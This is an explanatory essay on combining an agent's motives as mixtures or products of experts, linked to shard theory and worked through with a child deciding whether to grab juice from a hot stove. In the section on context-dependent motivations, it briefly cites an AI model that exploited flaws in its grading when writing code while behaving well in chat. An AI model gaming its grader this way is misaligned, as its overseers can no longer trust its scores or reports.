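# Multiplying or Mixing an Agent's Motivations: Products of Experts, Mixtures of Experts and Shard Theory

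## Motives as probability distributions over actions

A mixture of experts and a product of experts both combine several probability distributions into one. A mixture takes a weighted average of the distributions, while a product multiplies them together and rescales the result to sum to one. Both methods come from machine learning, where researchers use them mainly to model data such as images and text. They also suggest two ways an agent might combine its motives. People, and perhaps some trained AI systems, have several motives that bear on the same choice and must turn them into a single decision before acting.

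Whether motives combine like a mixture or like a product matters for shard theory, an account of how values form that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. In their view, a person's values are many separate influences on decisions, each active in some situations and dormant in others. If one influence pushes towards something dangerous and another pushes away from it, what the agent does depends a good deal on how the two combine.

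### Policies, logits and softmax

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. An agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how good or bad the current state is. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a lesson on the field's key concepts, distinguishes deterministic policies, which return one action for each state, from stochastic policies, which return probabilities from which the agent samples an action. A deterministic policy is a stochastic one with all its probability on a single action, so any policy can be described as a rule that gives a probability for each available action in each situation.

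A child in a kitchen sees a cup of juice on a hot stove. The child can take the cup, ask an adult for juice, or walk away. A child motivated only by juice might take the cup with probability 0.70, ask with probability 0.25 and walk away with probability 0.05. These illustrative probabilities are the child's policy in this situation. If the stove were cold, the same policy could give quite different probabilities.

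The definition also covers language models. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the state as the text so far and the actions as the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's vocabulary. The model gives every token a probability and samples one. Greedy decoding instead takes the most probable token every time, which makes the stochastic policy deterministic.

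A neural network rarely computes probabilities directly. Its last layer has one output per action, and each output is a score that can be any real number. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) the list of scores goes by the name of the preferences vector; the usual name for a single score is a logit. Softmax is the function that turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by the total, which makes them sum to one. With z(s, a) for the logit of action a in state s, the definition in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) comes to:

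π(a | s) = exp(z(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(z(s, b))

where π is the policy and the sum runs over all the available actions b. Suppose the three actions in the kitchen have logits of 2.64, 1.61 and 0. Exponentiating gives 14, 5 and 1, which add up to 20. Dividing by 20 gives 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the juice-minded child again.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits would multiply all three exponentials by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The first two logits differ by 1.03, and e to the power 1.03 is about 2.8, the ratio of 0.70 to 0.25. Softmax can make an action extremely unlikely, but it never gives it a probability of exactly zero, because the exponential of any finite number is positive.

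The scores can also be estimates of how much long-run reward each action will bring, instead of outputs from a network trained to produce a policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an algorithm that divides each estimate by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. Lowering the temperature makes a given difference in score matter more, but the order of the actions stays the same. At a temperature of 1 the child's logits give the probabilities above. At 0.5 they give roughly 0.88, 0.11 and 0.005, and at 2 they give 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14.

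### Motives, experts and shards

A motive is any part of an agent that, acting alone, would favour some actions over others. Thirst and fear of burns are motives in this sense, but so are much smaller things. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* counts the tendency to close a bracket after opening one as a motive. It describes a motivation as a pattern of computation that "votes for actions" according to beliefs about their consequences. The pattern's influence is how much the agent's action probabilities would change without it.

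A motive's distribution over actions is how often the agent would take each action if it faced the same situation many times with every other motive switched off. For the child's juice motive, these frequencies are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

These numbers depend on the child's beliefs as well as the child's desires. The juice motive puts only 0.25 on asking an adult, perhaps because adults are slow or sometimes refuse. An equally thirsty child who knew that the adult always agreed at once would ask far more often. A motive to avoid injury steers the child away from the stove only if the child knows that stoves burn.

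*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) formalizes this idea by representing an agent, or a subagent within it, as a probability distribution over outcomes. A preference for cats becomes a distribution that puts high probability on the sight and feel of petting a cat, and the agent's behaviour is a sample from that distribution. For a language model, the outcome and the action are the same thing, the next token. For a child, they differ, since having juice is an outcome and reaching for the stove is an action that may or may not bring it about. A distribution over actions already incorporates the agent's beliefs about their consequences.

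Lee and his co-authors then set the utility of an outcome, meaning how much an agent values it, equal to the logarithm of its probability. The juice motive's utilities are therefore −0.36, −1.39 and −3.00. Softmax turns these back into 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, because exponentiating undoes the logarithm, so a motive can be written as either probabilities or utilities.

The paper justifies using the logarithm by arguing that language models train on an objective equivalent to maximising the expected log-probability of the training text. That is a fair reason to treat log-probability as the implicit utility of the whole network. It is a weaker reason to treat it as the utility of each subagent, because the objective scores only the network's final output. The argument also doesn't obviously apply to agents whose training rewards them for something other than predicting text. Converting between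 scores and probabilities is just arithmetic, though, and works whether or not one accepts the argument about utility.

Turning a motive into a distribution loses some information. The safety motive gives each of the three actions a probability of one third whether they are all equally disastrous or all perfectly safe. The essay on behavioural selection describes two kinds of motivation that a distribution for a single situation also cannot distinguish. A sparse motivation is always present but rarely has anything to act on, like a constant wish to avoid burns in a house without a stove. A context-dependent motivation is present only in certain settings. The essay's example is an AI model studied by Anthropic researchers that exploited flaws in its grading when writing code but behaved well in chat.

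The essay treats "motivation" as a model of an AI's input-output behaviour, useful for predicting its decisions, and does not claim that the network contains a corresponding mechanism. A motive written as a probability distribution can be read the same way. It describes what the agent would do if that motive were the only influence on it, though it may not be possible to isolate that influence cleanly in an actual brain or network.

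In machine learning, a component of a combined model is called an expert, and an expert can stand for a motive. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, trained separate networks that each learned to handle a subset of the cases. On a vowel discrimination task, the procedure split the problem into pieces that very simple networks could solve. Geoffrey Hinton's *Products of Experts* (1999) instead uses experts that each capture one constraint on the data. In a model of English sentences, one expert can ensure that the tenses agree and another that the verb matches its subject in number. In both approaches, each expert produces its own output and a rule combines the outputs. Calling a motive an expert doesn't imply that it leads to good actions. The juice motive is an expert, and acting on it alone would burn the child's hand more often than not.

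Shards are a narrower category than motives. Pope and Turner define a shard as a set of contextually activated computations shaped by similar past reinforcement events. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), illustrates this with friendship. A friend's smile activates a person's reward centre, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. This forms a shard that influences later decisions in similar contexts. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* entry applies the word to artificial neural networks as well as biological ones. Every shard that steers behaviour is a motive, but a motive need not be a shard, because the definition of a motive does not specify its origin. For example, a rule that a programmer wrote into a robot by hand would be a motive but not a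 shard.

### Averaged, routed or multiplied

Suppose the child has a second motive, safety. On its own, this motive assigns probability 0.02 to taking juice from the stove and 0.49 to each of the other two actions, which are equally safe. When both motives bear on the choice, the child's behaviour could come from averaging the two distributions, routing the decision to one of them, or multiplying them.

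Averaging is the simplest to picture. Hinton's 1999 paper describes a mixture as equivalent to picking one component model at random and letting it produce the result. For the child, this would be like tossing a coin before every choice and then acting only on the desire for juice or only on the desire for safety.

Routing replaces the coin flip with a choice based on the situation. In *Mixtures of Experts*, a lecture for students, Hinton suggests using the input for each case to help decide which model to rely on. In the kitchen, seeing a glowing burner might give the safety motive all the weight, and the child's action probabilities would then be 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49. The gate, the function that sets the weights from the context, can also divide the weight unevenly among the experts. The result is still an average, but its weights change with the situation.

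Multiplying the two motives' distributions lets both motives influence every choice at once. *Approximate inference in Energy-Based Models* (Hinton, 2013) explains that a mixture, which averages the distributions, adds its components' contributions as probabilities, while a product adds them as log-probabilities. On Lee et al.'s view of utility, adding log-probabilities means adding the action's utilities under each motive.

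The table puts the motives beside an equal mixture, which gives each of them a weight of one half, and beside their product.

| | Take juice from the hot stove | Ask an adult for juice | Walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice motive alone | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Safety motive alone | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Equal mixture | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.15 |

In the mixture, strong support from one motive is enough to keep an action fairly likely, so the child still reaches for the stove more than a third of the time. In the product, the safety motive's probability of 0.02 for reaching is low enough to prevent it most of the time, even though the juice motive gives reaching its highest probability.

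A child who always took the most probable action would ask an adult under either rule, so the difference between the rules would be easy to miss. Asking leads the next most probable action by 0.01 in the mixture and by 0.61 in the product. If 0.02 of the juice motive's probability moved from asking to grabbing, the hot stove would become the mixture's most probable action, while the product would still give asking an adult a probability of about 0.74.

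## Gated mixtures: context picks which expert acts

The equal mixture of juice and safety ignores the situation, and a gated mixture takes it into account. The standard design comes from the 1991 paper by Jacobs and colleagues. Their system has several expert networks and one gating network, and it works in four steps:

1. The input, here the situation s, goes to every expert and to the gate.
2. Each expert i produces an answer of its own. For an agent, the answer is a distribution over actions, p_i(a | s).
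3. The gate produces one score per expert, and softmax turns the scores into weights g_i(s).
4. A selector picks one expert at random, expert i with probability g_i(s), and the system outputs that expert's answer.

The agent can arrive at action a through any of its experts. The chance that it does so through expert i is the chance of picking that expert times the chance that the expert then chooses a. Adding these up gives the policy of the whole system:

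p(a | s) = Σ_i g_i(s) p_i(a | s)

Suppose a glowing burner leads the gate to put 0.9 on the safety motive and 0.1 on juice. The child then reaches for the stove with probability 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.70, or about 0.09, asks an adult with probability 0.47 and walks away with probability 0.45. The product also gave the stove 0.09, but it gave asking 0.76 and walking away 0.15. The gate makes the child about as safe as the product does, but it does so by reducing the juice motive's influence over every choice, including the choice between asking and walking away, where the safety motive has no preference.

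Letting the weights vary with the input extends what a set of simple experts can do. *Peirce in the Machine* (Rushing, 2025) compares mixtures of experts with ensembles, which average their members using the same weights for every input. In one experiment, both kinds of model had only straight-line regressions to fit noisy data from polynomial curves. Gated mixtures of two to four lines matched or beat a Bayesian average over all possible lines, and the gap was widest for the larger mixtures on the higher-degree curves. A fixed-weight average of straight lines is still a straight line, but a gate can use different lines for low and high inputs. By the same reasoning, an agent with a few simple motives and a good gate can behave in complicated ways.

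### Drawing, averaging and routing

Descriptions of mixtures of experts often don't distinguish between drawing one expert at random, averaging the experts' outputs, and sending each case to the expert with the highest weight.

The 1991 design draws one expert according to the gate's probabilities. *Information Maximizing Curriculum* (2023), which trains mixtures by imitation, does the same, sampling an expert from the gate and then an action from that expert. As with the coin toss between juice and safety, this gives the same policy as averaging the experts' probabilities, even though a single motive determines each action. Social choice theorists call the equivalent voting procedure a random dictatorship.

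Averaging the experts' outputs, instead of drawing one expert, makes sense only when an action is a number or a list of numbers, such as a steering angle. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) compare the two methods in *Probabilistic Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for experts whose distributions are bell curves. If the agent draws one expert, the combined distribution keeps a peak for each of them. If it samples an action from every expert and takes the weighted average, the combined distribution is a single bell curve centred between them. For example, if a child had one motive to go round a table on the left and another to go round on the right, averaging the two would make the child walk into the table.

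Ren and colleagues compared averaging the experts with drawing one of them on six simulated robot-control tasks. Measured by the area under the learning curve, averaging did worse than an ordinary single-peaked policy on five tasks, while their own method, which draws an expert, did better than the ordinary policy on five. Some of that improvement comes from how they trained the gate, since two other ways of training a gate to draw an expert did worse than the ordinary policy on most tasks.

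Routing gives all the weight to one expert, so the inputs divide into regions that each use a single expert. Rushing calls this a top-expert mixture. (The routers in large language models usually pick a few experts per token.) Routing is sensitive to small errors near the border between regions. If the gate's weight on juice rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the child's chance of reaching for the hot stove rises from 0.35 to 0.37 when an expert is drawn at random according to the weights, but from 0.02 to 0.70 under routing.

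### Errors that make experts cooperate or compete

What the experts learn depends on which of these procedures the training error assumes. Two earlier systems, Jacobs and colleagues explain, compared the desired output d with a blend of the experts' outputs o_i:

E = ‖d − Σ_i g_i o_i‖²

where ‖·‖² is the squared distance. Take a desired output of 1 and two equally weighted experts that output 3 and −1. Their blend is 1, so the error is zero, although each expert is wrong by 2. If the first expert moves to 2, the blend falls to 0.5 and the second expert has to move from −1 to 0 to make up for it. Each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave. Experts trained this way cooperate, and the solutions tend to use many experts for every case.

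The paper's remedy is to measure the error that the selector would produce on average:

E = Σ_i g_i ‖d − o_i‖²

Now the outputs 3 and −1 give an error of 4, and each expert has to move towards 1 regardless of the other's output. The experts still affect each other through the gate. An expert whose error on a case is below the weighted average gains weight for that case, and the rest lose weight because the weights sum to one. The experts therefore compete for cases, and training tends to end with one expert handling each case.

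For their experiments Jacobs and colleagues used a third error function, which performed better:

E = −log Σ_i g_i exp(−½‖d − o_i‖²)

Up to a constant, this is the negative log-probability of the desired output when the selector picks an expert and the output then falls on a bell curve centred on that expert's answer. Its advantage over the second function shows early in training. If two experts have equal weights and miss the target by 1.5 and 3, the second function pushes each in proportion to its weight times its miss, so the worse expert moves twice as fast. The third function also scales the push by how well each expert fits compared with the others, which comes to 0.97 for the better one and 0.03 for the worse. The better expert then moves about fifteen times as fast as the worse one, so an expert that starts slightly ahead on some kind of case soon specialises in it.

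Ren and colleagues found a similar effect when training on reward. Updating all the experts on every step tended to make them alike, but updating only the one whose action looked best kept them distinct.

### Credit for an action

The factors 0.97 and 0.03 are each expert's share of the credit for the output. For experts that are distributions over actions, the share is:

r_i = g_i(s) p_i(a | s) / Σ_j g_j(s) p_j(a | s)

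This is Bayes' rule. The weight g_i is the probability of picking expert i before seeing the action, and r_i is the probability that expert i produced the action, given what it was. Suppose a child's juice and safety motives have equal weights. If the child reaches for the hot stove, the juice motive's credit is 0.35/0.36, or 0.97. If the child asks an adult, the juice motive's credit is 0.34 and the safety motive's is 0.66.

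The credit follows from training the mixture to make an observed action more probable, which means raising log p(a | s). Only the term g_i p_i in the sum depends on expert i's parameters, so the gradient with respect to them is g_i ∇p_i / p. Since ∇p_i equals p_i ∇log p_i, this becomes r_i ∇log p_i. In other words, each expert learns from the example as it would on its own, scaled by its credit. For the gate, write z_i for its score for expert i. Differentiating the softmax gives

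∂ log p(a | s) / ∂z_i = r_i − g_i

so the gate's weights move towards the credits. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, derive both results for bell-curve experts, and note that typically only one expert has a large share of the credit for any one input.

That derivation assumes a teacher who supplies the right action. An agent that learns from reward has only its own action and the reward it received. The usual policy-gradient method multiplies the same updates by the advantage A, which is how much better the result was than the agent's average in that situation. The gate's score for expert i then changes by A(r_i − g_i) times a learning rate.

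Suppose the child's reward is −1 for reaching for the stove, +1 for asking an adult and 0 for walking away. An equal mixture earns 0.01 on average. After the child reaches for the stove, A is −1.01 and the juice motive's score falls by 0.48, so its credit for the action counts against it. After the child asks an adult and gets juice, A is 0.99 and the safety motive's score rises by 0.16, although juice has nothing to do with that motive. Credit depends on how probable each motive made the action, not on why the motive favoured it.

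The gate's updates are sensible, though, when averaged over the actions the agent might take. Let R_i be the average reward that expert i would earn acting alone, and let R be the mixture's average reward. Multiplying r_i by each action's reward and averaging over actions with probabilities p(a | s) cancels the denominator of r_i and leaves g_i R_i. The average change in expert i's score is therefore g_i(R_i − R). The juice motive alone would earn −0.45 and the safety motive 0.47, so weight moves to the safety motive on average.

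Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that, when the experts are fixed and the weights are the same in every context, such updates shrink the weight of every expert whose average reward is below the best expert's to zero. Even a motive that gets only slightly less reward than the best one disappears in the long run.

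They also tested the idea on a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. Supervised training taught the model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. Alice answered questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B, and Bob did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded correct answers on A questions only. The probability of answering as Alice went to 1, accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to 0, although the questions were identical apart from the label. If the weights had depended on the label and training had covered both labels, the best solution would have used Alice for A and Bob for B. The setup is artificial because the researchers built in the two characters by hand, but it shows that reward can eliminate a component needed in other contexts.

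Other ways of training on reward assign credit differently. *Learning Exploration Strategies to Solve Real-World Marble Runs* (2023) divides each recorded action's advantage by a constant, takes the exponential, and multiplies the action's log-probability by the result. This multiplier is always positive, so even a bad action earns its experts a little positive credit. Ren and colleagues sample one action from every expert, estimate each action's long-run reward, and move the gate's weights towards how often each expert's action has the highest estimate, so an expert can gain weight for an action that the agent never took.

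### What the gate sees decides how the work divides

The main experiment in the 1991 paper tested whether experts would divide a task sensibly without being told how. The task was to tell four vowels apart using the frequencies of the first two formants, which are resonances of the vocal tract. The recordings came from 75 speakers, 50 for training and 25 for testing. On a plot of the two frequencies, the vowels form two pairs, and the vowels within each pair overlap. Jacobs and colleagues compared mixtures of 4 or 8 experts, each limited to a single straight boundary, with ordinary networks that had one hidden layer of 6 or 12 units. They ran each system 25 times.

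Every system classified 90% of the test cases correctly, but the mixtures learned faster. They took 1,124 and 1,083 passes through the data on average to reach the target error, compared with 2,209 and 2,435 for the ordinary networks. The gate gave one pair of vowels to one expert and the other pair to one or two others. In every run the remaining experts ended with weights of effectively zero.

cybertronai's *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, an online replication with published code, reproduced the division of labour but not the speed. Two of its four experts did all the work, one for each pair of vowels. Over five runs the mixture reached a mean test accuracy of 0.928, against 0.901 for an ordinary network with the same number of parameters, but it took 22 passes on average to reach 90% accuracy and the ordinary network took 12. The replication blames its use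 of only two input numbers for the lost speed advantage. That can't be the reason, because the original experiment used the same two. The two studies also differ in error function, update schedule and stopping rule, any of which could matter.

*Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1990) used a harder version of the task, with ten vowels, and varied the gate's input. In most conditions the experts received only the two formant frequencies, and the gate received only facts about the speaker. An ordinary network received all of these inputs together. The table gives the percentage of errors on speakers who were not in the training data.

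| Information besides the formants | Mixture | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| None (the gate also sees the formants) | 15.1 | 23.3 |
| Man, woman or child | 13.5 | 18.4 |
| The speaker's range of formant frequencies | 12.8 | 16.2 |
| Both of the above | 6.2 | 16.1 |
| The speaker's identity | 6.4 | not tested |

The mixtures made fewer errors in every comparison. The widest gap, 6.2 against 16.1, is partly due to a staged training procedure that Nowlan and Hinton found hard to apply to a single network. They first trained three experts while the gate received only the man, woman or child category. They then copied the experts and specialised the copies once the gate also received the formant range.

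How the experts divided the work depended on the gate's input. When the gate received only formants, the experts divided the vowels roughly by tongue position, and a single expert always handled the four vowels made with the tongue at the front of the mouth. When the gate received the speaker's identity, the experts divided the speakers instead, although the system had not been told which speakers were men, women or children. In a typical run, one expert handled 84% of the men and none of the children, another handled 87% of the children, and a third handled 43% of the women and hardly any men.

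Jacobs and Jordan saw the same thing in a simulated robot arm that moved objects of different weights. Their gate received each object's name but not its mass, and the experts still specialized in light, medium and heavy loads. The gate groups contexts by which expert works best in them, but it can only distinguish contexts that differ in its input. An agent whose gate receives only the location will have separate motives for the kitchen and the garden, even if the important difference is whether something is hot.

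Jordan and Jacobs (1994), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, arrange the gates in a tree. In the kitchen, a top gate might decide between a hazardous and an ordinary situation, and a lower gate might choose among the motives for that kind of situation. An expert's overall weight is the product of the gate weights along its branch, and these products sum to one, so the whole tree is still a mixture. The EM algorithm alternates between computing every expert's credit for every example and refitting the experts and gates with those credits as fixed weights.

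### Why no expert can veto

A mixture cannot let one motive block an action that another motive favours. Separate expert i from the rest of the sum:

p(a | s) = g_i p_i(a | s) + Σ_{j≠i} g_j p_j(a | s) ≥ g_i p_i(a | s)

The inequality holds because weights and probabilities are never negative, so the other experts can only add to the first term. In the equal mixture, the juice motive keeps the hot stove's probability at or above 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35. The actual probability was 0.36, so a safety motive that gave the stove a probability of exactly zero would have lowered the total by only 0.01.

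Adding more cautious motives dilutes the juice motive without blocking it. With ten equally weighted motives, nine of which give touching the stove zero probability, the child still reaches for it 7% of the time. A mixture can protect against a dangerous motive only through the gate, which here would have to cut the juice motive's weight to about 0.014 to bring the figure below 1%.

The bound also covers routing, where the chosen expert has weight 1. If a hard gate picks the juice motive, the child reaches for the stove with probability 0.70, as if the safety motive did not exist. The bound does not apply to averaged outputs, which can be actions that no expert would have chosen.

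Ubukata, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts*, treat it as an advantage that no single expert in a mixture can veto a step. Their program searches for an air-traffic controller that never lets planes collide, and its experts propose which step of the search to try next. Each expert was trained on particular numbers of planes and altitude levels and does badly on problems far from those. If one expert wrongly gives a crucial step a low probability, the others can keep it available. On a grid of 225 test problems, the mixtures solved more than any single expert, and the largest gain came from going from one expert to two.

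In that search, an expert often assigns a step low probability because the step is unfamiliar, and trying a useless step only wastes time. At the stove, the low probability reflects a danger, and ignoring it leads to a burn. Whether an agent is better off without vetoes depends on which kind of error is more common and more harmful.

### When the gate is wrong

A gated mixture needs its gate to detect the situations in which each motive matters. Suppose the stove is hot but not glowing, and the child's gate responds only to the glow. The gate gives the juice motive a weight near 1, so the child reaches for the cup with a probability near 0.70. The safety motive may still give reaching a probability of only 0.02, perhaps because the child saw an adult cooking a minute ago, but this has almost no effect because the formula multiplies it by a weight near zero. In the 1991 design, the gate's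 weights don't depend on the experts' distributions.

One possible repair is to let the weights depend on each expert's confidence. Ubukata and colleagues start from an expert's past success on similar problems, subtract the entropy of its probabilities (how spread out they are), and add the gap between its two most probable actions. In the kitchen this would make things worse. The juice motive strongly prefers one action, while the safety motive rules out one action and splits the rest evenly between the other two, so it looks undecided. With equal records of past success, both of the paper's coefficients at 1 and the probabilities unchanged, the rule gives the juice motive a weight of 0.62, and the chance of reaching for the stove rises from 0.36 to 0.44. The rule measures confidence in one best action, so it can treat a motive that is certain about what to avoid as undecided.

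Training may also be slow to correct a bad gate, because the update r_i − g_i equals g_i(p_i/p − 1), which shrinks along with the expert's weight. With equal weights, reaching for the hot stove moves the safety motive's score by about 0.47 for each unit of advantage. If the safety motive's weight has dropped to 0.001, the same burn moves its score by about 0.001, nearly five hundred times less. *MPC-Net* (2019) describes the extreme case, in which a gate that selects too sharply after an unlucky start leaves some experts out completely, so they never receive updates. Nowlan and Hinton avoided an unlucky start by setting the gate's final layer to zero, which gave every expert the same weight at first.

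The child still learns from the burn. Because the safety motive's weight is 0.001, nearly all of the update goes to the juice expert, whose probability of reaching for hot stoves falls. After enough burns the child is careful around this stove, but mainly because the juice expert has changed. The safety motive's weight has hardly increased, so if the child later meets a different hazard that the gate also fails to recognise, the safety motive will again have almost no influence on what the child does.

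## Products of experts: every expert can block an action

A product of experts has no gate, so nothing in the kitchen can switch the safety motive off. Its probability of 0.02 for the hot stove enters every choice, whether or not the burner glows. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, states the rule for models of data. For actions it reads:

p(a | s) = Π_i p_i(a | s) / Σ_b Π_i p_i(b | s)

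The symbol Π means multiplying over all the experts, and the sum on the bottom does the rescaling. For the child, the calculation behind the product's probabilities of 0.09, 0.76 and 0.15 is:

| | Juice | Safety | Multiplied | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take juice from the hot stove | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.0140 | 0.09 |
| Ask an adult for juice | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.1225 | 0.76 |
| Walk away | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.0245 | 0.15 |
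| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.1610 | 1 |

In his 2013 lecture, Hinton describes a slow but correct way to sample from a product. Every expert draws an answer independently, and they all redraw until their answers agree, so a product produces only actions that every motive has drawn. The total of 0.161 is the probability that the juice and safety motives draw the same action in a given round. The child would need about six rounds per decision, and the agreed action would be asking an adult 76% of the time.

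### Sharper than any one expert

The product assigns a probability of 0.76 to asking an adult, although neither motive alone assigns it more than 0.49. A mixture could not reach 0.76, because an average never exceeds its largest term. The product can because the two motives put probability on different wrong actions, the juice motive on the hot stove and the safety motive on walking away. Hinton's general condition is that each expert can put a lot of probability on wrong answers, provided that different experts put it on different ones.

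His example is a model of faces. About 35 numbers describe a face's shape, pose, expression and lighting, and a person who sees a face in good light can determine all of them precisely. A mixture of a manageable number of models cannot be this precise, because each model has to be broad to cover its share of the possible faces, and averaging the models doesn't make the result sharper. In a product, each expert can constrain a few of the numbers and leave the rest open.

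Multiplying opposed experts can also spread probability more evenly than either expert does alone. If one motive gives two actions probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 and another gives them 0.02 and 0.98, the normalized product gives each action 0.5.

Hinton's simplest demonstration uses points in a plane that form 24 tight clusters on a grid with one position empty. He fitted a product of 15 experts, each a bell curve mixed with a uniform background. After 2,000 updates, ten of the bell curves had stretched into long, thin ellipses along one axis or the other, and each cluster lay where two of them crossed. The other five stayed broad. A mixture of bell curves would need 24, one for each cluster.

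The fitted product also generated points at the empty position when Hinton sampled from it. The experts for that row and that column each allowed the position, and no expert represented the combination. An agent whose motives combine this way would extend them to combinations of circumstances it had never met. That helps if a combination is missing only because it is rare, but hurts if it is missing because it is dangerous.

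Hinton also tried a harder test, recognising handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, he trained products of experts on images of that digit alone. The products were restricted Boltzmann machines, networks in which each hidden unit acts as one expert on the pixels. A small classifier then compared a new image's scores under the ten sets of models. It misclassified 1.1% of test images, against 5.1% for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. Hinton points out that the 1.1% is a biased estimate of performance on new images, because he tried several network architectures and reported the one that did best on the test images.

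Mayraz and Hinton, in *Recognizing Hand-written Digits Using Hierarchical Products of Experts*, avoided that problem by using separate images to choose the model size. On MNIST, a larger set of digits, their products had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 5.0% for nearest neighbours. The best methods in their comparison, which learned to tell the digits apart directly, reached about 1%. Both studies show that many simple experts, multiplied together, can describe complicated data, but neither involves an agent choosing actions.

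### Absolute and soft vetoes

Cao and Fleet (2014) write in *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion* that each expert in a product has "veto" power, because a low probability from one expert is enough to make the combined probability low.

If one expert gives an action a probability of exactly zero, no other expert can override the veto. Suppose the safety motive gives the hot stove zero and the other two actions 0.5 each. The product is then 0, 0.83 and 0.17, and adding more juice motives can't change the zero. In the mixture of ten motives, there was still a 7% chance of touching the stove even though nine motives gave it zero. But if another motive gave zero to both asking and walking away, all three products would be zero and could not be rescaled into probabilities.

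Softmax never gives a zero, so a motive that uses it has only a soft veto. How soft depends on the range of its logits. If expert i's highest and lowest logits differ by at most B, then for any two actions a and b:

p_i(a | s) / p_i(b | s) = exp(z_i(a) − z_i(b)) ≥ e^(−B)

Dividing the product's probability for a by its probability for b cancels the rescaling total, so the product's odds of a against b are the experts' odds multiplied together. Adding expert i to a product can therefore cut these odds by at most a factor of e^B.

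The safety motive's logits span 3.2, and e^3.2 is about 24.5. The juice motive alone makes reaching for the stove 2.8 times as likely as asking. Adding the safety motive divides those odds by 24.5, which gives about 0.11, the ratio of 0.09 to 0.76. A span of about 14.7 would reduce the chance of reaching for the stove to one in a million.

Enough opposing motives can overcome a soft veto. With three copies of the juice motive and one safety motive, the child reaches for the stove with probability 0.47, and with four copies, 0.71. Safety motives add up in the same way. With one juice motive and two safety motives, the probability falls to 0.004, compared with 0.25 in an equal mixture of the three.

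### Overconfident experts

Hinton warns in his lecture that overconfident experts are a particular danger in a product. Suppose the stove has been off since yesterday, so there is no longer any reason not to take the cup, but the safety motive still gives taking it a probability of 0.02. The juice motive alone would take the cup 70% of the time. The mistaken safety motive lowers this to 9% in a product and 36% in an equal mixture.

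Hinton adds that vague experts work well because their product can still be sharp. One safety motive with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 would only halve the odds of the hot stove, but five such motives would cut them by a factor of 32.

Cao and Fleet measured the harm on three prediction problems, including apartment prices in the UK. For each problem they trained 512 experts on 256 data points each. Every expert was a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a bell curve whose width shows its uncertainty. The product's squared errors were about the same as or better than those of plain averaging, but its uncertainty estimates were far worse. On a score that penalises giving the true answer a low probability, where lower is better, the product scored between 205 and more than 3,600, while a mixture of the same experts scored between −1.4 and 0.6.

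Cao and Fleet blame individual experts that were overconfident in bad predictions. The number of experts probably contributed too. Multiplying bell curves adds their precisions (one divided by the variance), so the product of 512 equally uncertain experts has 1/512 of the variance of each one, even at a point where none of them has relevant data.

The same overcounting happens whenever experts share their errors. *Predicting Only from Selected Evidence* (2026), which concerns diagnosis from recordings of the brain's electrical activity, analyses two bell-curve experts with correlated errors. A plain product is overconfident whenever the correlation is above zero, because it treats duplicated evidence as independent. Raising both experts to a power between one half and one corrects this, and the right power gets closer to one half as the correlation rises. The child's four juice motives cause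 the same problem if they are really one desire counted four times. Cao and Fleet let each expert's power depend on the input.

### Experts that can abstain

The experts in the grid demonstration have some protection against overconfidence built in. Hinton calls them "unigauss" experts, because each mixes a bell curve with a uniform distribution:

p_i(x) = π_i N(x | μ_i, Σ_i) + (1 − π_i) / r

N is the bell curve with mean μ_i and covariance Σ_i, π_i is its share of the mixture, and r is the size of the range the uniform part covers. A uniform distribution multiplies every option by the same number, which the rescaling cancels, so an expert that uses only its uniform part has no effect on the product.

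The same method works for actions. If the safety motive abstains with probability 0.3, its distribution becomes 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times a uniform distribution over the three actions. This gives the stove 0.114 and each of the other actions 0.443. Multiplying by the juice motive and rescaling gives 0.38 for the stove and 0.52 and 0.10 for the other two, so the stove is about four times as likely as before.

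The product gives the stove a probability of 0.38. If the child simply ignored the safety motive on a random 30% of occasions, the probability would be 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.27. The product is higher because conflict between the motives makes abstention more likely. When both motives draw until they agree, an abstaining safety motive picks at random from three actions and matches the juice motive a third of the time, while an active one matches it only 16% of the time. The safety motive is therefore abstaining in 47% of the rounds that end in agreement, compared with 30% of all rounds.

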